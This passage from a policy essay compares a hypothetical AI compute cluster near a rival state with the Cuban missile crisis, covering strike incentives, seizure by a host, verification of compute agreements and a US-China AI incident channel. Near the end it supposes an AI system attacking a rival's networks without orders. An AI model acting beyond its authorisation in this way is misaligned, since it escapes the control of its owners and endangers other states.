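which is less than the flight time of a ballistic missile from 200 km away. Faster transfers are already part of ordinary work. In an experiment in *TensorHub* (2026), chips in one data centre waited 7.8 seconds for weights from another by a standard method, and the first of them waited only 2.5 seconds by a new one. A company would probably have saved copies elsewhere long before a crisis. It would still lose the chips and perhaps some recent work, but it would have no reason to "fire" anything early.

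### The eight conditions applied

The table scores the imaginary cluster on the eight conditions used earlier to compare missile deployments.

| | Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Cluster 200 km from the rival | Same cluster at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from proximity | high | low | none |
| Overall balance | high | depends on the model | the same |
| Secrecy | high | low for the building, high for its work | the same |
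| Public warning | high | none known | none known |
| Visible interval | about two weeks | about two years for the building, unclear for the model | the same |
| Local ability | high | high | low |
| Host's part | medium, consent only | high, supplies land and power | no host |
| Ease of removal | high | medium for chips, none for copied weights | low for chips, none for copied weights |

Moving missiles to Cuba changed the overall balance in 1962, but moving an AI cluster abroad would not. A model that gave its owner a decisive advantage would do so wherever the cluster was, so a government that feared the model should fear a cluster in its rival's own country just as much.

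Either cluster would be hard to hide, but its purpose would be much easier to conceal. Running constantly, it would use 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its power lines and cooling plant would be visible from above. In 1962, Soviet ships sailed to Cuba in plain view, but Khrushchev hid their cargo. A training run leaves even less to photograph than a missile does, and the same chips can process customers' questions one week and train a military model the next.

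The rival would therefore have plenty of notice of the building but perhaps none of the dangerous model. Two years, like the four before the Jupiters became operational, is long enough for protests and bargaining. In October 1962, McNamara could argue that an air strike had to come before the sites were ready because he had some idea from photographs of when that would be. But nobody could tell a president or a party leader with much confidence when an AI model would become dangerous.

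No government is publicly known to have warned a rival against building an AI cluster near its border, as Kennedy warned against offensive weapons in Cuba. The proponents of MAIM want governments to say in advance how they would respond to a dangerous AI project. If a government did so before construction started, the owner might build elsewhere. A later warning could leave the government with little choice but to act, as Kennedy's did. Such warnings are especially risky for AI because a dangerous project is much harder to define than a missile on a launch pad. A government could be committed to acting on evidence that others did not accept.

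The host would have more influence than Castro had, because it supplies the cluster's electricity and can cut it off. The rival could therefore use economic pressure on the host, rather than force, to get rid of the cluster. The United States is Mexico's largest trading partner and China is Vietnam's, so either could make hosting a cluster very expensive for its neighbor. Kennedy had little economic leverage over Cuba, because he had already cut off most trade and was trying to overthrow its government.

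Washington can also withhold chips. On 16 November 2026 it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies headquartered in the United States. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

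China cannot do the same to an American cluster, because American companies design the chips. Both governments might still prefer a slow economic fight to a military one, and the November dispute followed that pattern. The rules depended on who used the chips, regardless of where the building was, which makes sense if distance makes so little difference to what an AI system can do.

### How a crisis could still follow

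The best reason to expect a crisis anyway is that a government might think it safer to strike a facility in a third country than to strike the facility's owner. Suppose Chinese leaders believed an American model would soon leave China defenceless, or American leaders believed the same of a Chinese one. They might judge that bombing a facility near Hanoi or Monterrey was less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing the rival's homeland.

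Moving the cluster abroad therefore lowers the expected cost of an attack. Whether the attack would achieve much depends on what else the owner has. Suppose the owner has 5 gigawatts of clusters working together on a model, with 1 gigawatt of it abroad. If an attack destroys the foreign part at the start of a 100-day run, the rest will need

100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 days

A rival would gain little from an act of war that caused a delay of only 25 days. But if 4 of the 5 gigawatts were abroad, the remaining gigawatt would need 500 days to do the same work. These figures assume that the sites can share the work efficiently, which is still uncertain over long distances, but the two cases would differ greatly even if the figures were wrong by a fairly large amount.

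So the danger is greatest when the owner has put most of its training capacity in an exposed place and would struggle to replace it. A rival that expected the owner to train a model that gave it a decisive advantage would then have a reason to attack quickly and a target within reach. Watching the chips arrive would add to the danger, because the rival might imagine a deadline even without good evidence of one. An attack on such a facility would be the nearest AI equivalent to the air strike that Kennedy considered, except that the missiles in Cuba could have been used to retaliate.

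An attacker could easily be wrong to think that a facility in a third country is a safe target. The attack would probably kill the owner's citizens along with the host's, and the owner could retaliate somewhere else. Kennedy worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets would take West Berlin. If the United States and China each had a cluster near the other, each could answer an attack on its cluster by destroying the other's, so both might hold back. That restraint would be weaker if only one side had much to lose abroad, which is likely while American companies build most of the large foreign sites.

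Military use is another possible cause. Armed forces have reason to want a large cluster nearby because an enemy can cut undersea cables. A local cluster could go on analysing images and planning operations after the connection to home was lost. Delay is a weaker reason. An interceptor flying at 2 km per second covers 200 metres during a 100-millisecond round trip, so a computer 10,000 km away could not guide it in its last moments. But this guidance runs on small computers in the weapon or beside the launcher and does not need half a million chips.

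The rival would have grounds to treat such a cluster as a military base. Iran treated Amazon's data centre in Bahrain as one, but only during a war. In peacetime, states have tolerated many foreign bases near their borders, including the Jupiter missile sites, and a cluster that helped with planning would be less threatening than nuclear missiles. The rival would probably target the cluster early in a war, but its presence would be unlikely to start one.

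A more serious problem is that a hostile host might seize the facility. The owner of an AI model can send the weights to an ally without building anything there, but an ally without chips can run only a few copies. A host that seized a building with 500,000 chips could use the model on a much larger scale, perhaps for hacking or weapons research. This is one case in which the building's location adds to the threat. Moscow saw a similar danger in leaving tactical nuclear weapons with Castro. The owner might be able to erase the machines remotely, but it could not count on doing so after losing control of the site.

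Secret construction would be most dangerous if it followed an assurance. A government might tell its rival that a site was for ordinary cloud services while training a military model there. It might also divide the work among several smaller sites that attracted little attention. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would average about 435 megawatts each, and smaller ones would look even more ordinary. If the rival found out, its leaders would be in Kennedy's position on 16 October 1962. Deception alone did not cause a crisis at Cienfuegos, but it would be more likely to cause one after a public promise, or if the rival already thought it was running out of time.

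### What the two sides could trade

In 1962 each government removed missiles that the other wanted gone. In an equivalent bargain, the United States might close its cluster near Hanoi in exchange for China closing one near Monterrey.

Inspectors could verify much of this by counting the chips, recording their serial numbers and watching workers load them onto aircraft. Inspectors did similar work under the INF Treaty. The building could stay and serve another purpose, as long as somebody checked what equipment came in afterwards.

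No inspector could prove that the owner had deleted every copy of a model, since a copy could be on any storage system in the world large enough to hold it. In 1962, American intelligence failed to find 98 tactical nuclear warheads on one island, though each was a large metal object that needed cooling and a guard. The owner could also take the chips home, install them in another building and keep using them.

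A deal to move AI facilities home would be much less useful to the rival than the withdrawal from Cuba was to Kennedy. An R-12 missile could no longer reach Washington once it was back in the Soviet Union, but a model moved back to the United States or China could do almost everything it did before, and its computers would now be out of range of cheap drones. A government that feared the model might even prefer the cluster to stay nearby, where that government could threaten to destroy it. A trade over location therefore makes sense mainly if the rival fears what the host or local armed forces will do with the cluster, rather than the AI itself.

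The host might also refuse. Castro kept inspectors out of Cuba, and Turkey gave up its Jupiters only after months of bargaining over aid and aircraft. The host of a data centre could have a stronger legal position than Cuba or Turkey had. An Emirati company is building the campus in Abu Dhabi, so an American president could not order its removal but could cut off new chips and services. A host that had built power stations for the cluster would also want compensation.

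Secrecy would be difficult too. Commercial satellites now photograph large building sites, and a listed company would have to explain a multi-billion-dollar loss to its shareholders. But modernisation, the excuse Washington gave Turkey, might still work. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a company could say it was putting the new ones elsewhere for commercial reasons.

The alternative is to limit what both sides do with their computing, wherever it is. This would address the fear of the model directly but require much more intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to know where the large clusters were, tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, and have some confidence that no important cluster was hidden. Power meters and chip counts help locate large clusters, but they are poor evidence of whether a cluster is doing forbidden training, because a chip can draw much the same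 power training a model as running one.

Research on these checks is still at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could monitor computing they already know about and which computing they would need to monitor during a halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to lead to human extinction by default. They want states to build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which they call an "Off Switch", and eventually to use it. Many governments would reject that aim, but a narrower agreement between two countries would need answers to many of the same questions.

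Barnett and Scher also consider a world like the one MAIM describes and rate its risk of war as high. They argue that it would be stable only if rivals could see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for other governments to get in, a balance that would be hard to maintain for years. They think projects are probably easy to see and sabotage at present, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but could become harder to see and sabotage.

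Distributed training is one way this could happen, and it would also make a compute agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to monitor many ordinary-looking sites and the traffic between them, instead of a few enormous sites. If the simulations of long-distance delay are right, spreading training across sites still slows it enough to discourage the practice, at least with current methods. An agreement would be easier to verify now than after engineers had eliminated that slowdown.

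### The American and Chinese AI channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but it is not clear whether it works yet. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced plans for the channel and for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which kinds of incident it would cover or what form the warnings would take.

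The two governments' texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match on the main points but use different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council continued to call it AI. The difference in names is harmless in itself, but a disagreement about what counts as an incident would be harmful.

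Before Trump's next trip to China, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the direct channel. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. But The Straits Times described the governments at that point as having agreed only "in principle to explore" a system for notifying each other of incidents, which is weaker than September's promise to establish one.

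The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would take place on the 27th of the month. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the notification system as still unclear. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it said Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

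The Shenzhen summit produced one understanding about military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Robert Kennedy's promise about the Jupiters was also spoken, but the Soviet Union could check it by seeing whether the missiles left. An outsider has no such way to tell whether an officer reviewed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

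A fast channel between the two governments could still prevent some crises. If an AI system in the cluster near Hanoi or Monterrey attacked the rival's computer networks without orders, the owner could quickly tell the rival that the attack was unauthorized and shut the system down. Washington and Moscow had no such channel on 27 October 1962. The message would help only if the rival believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident.

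Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants the two countries to put the notification system into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. That would be useful, but it would not cover a cluster that one government deliberately built near the other, because that would not be an accident. The two governments could discuss such a cluster in their wider dialogue, if those talks are taking place.
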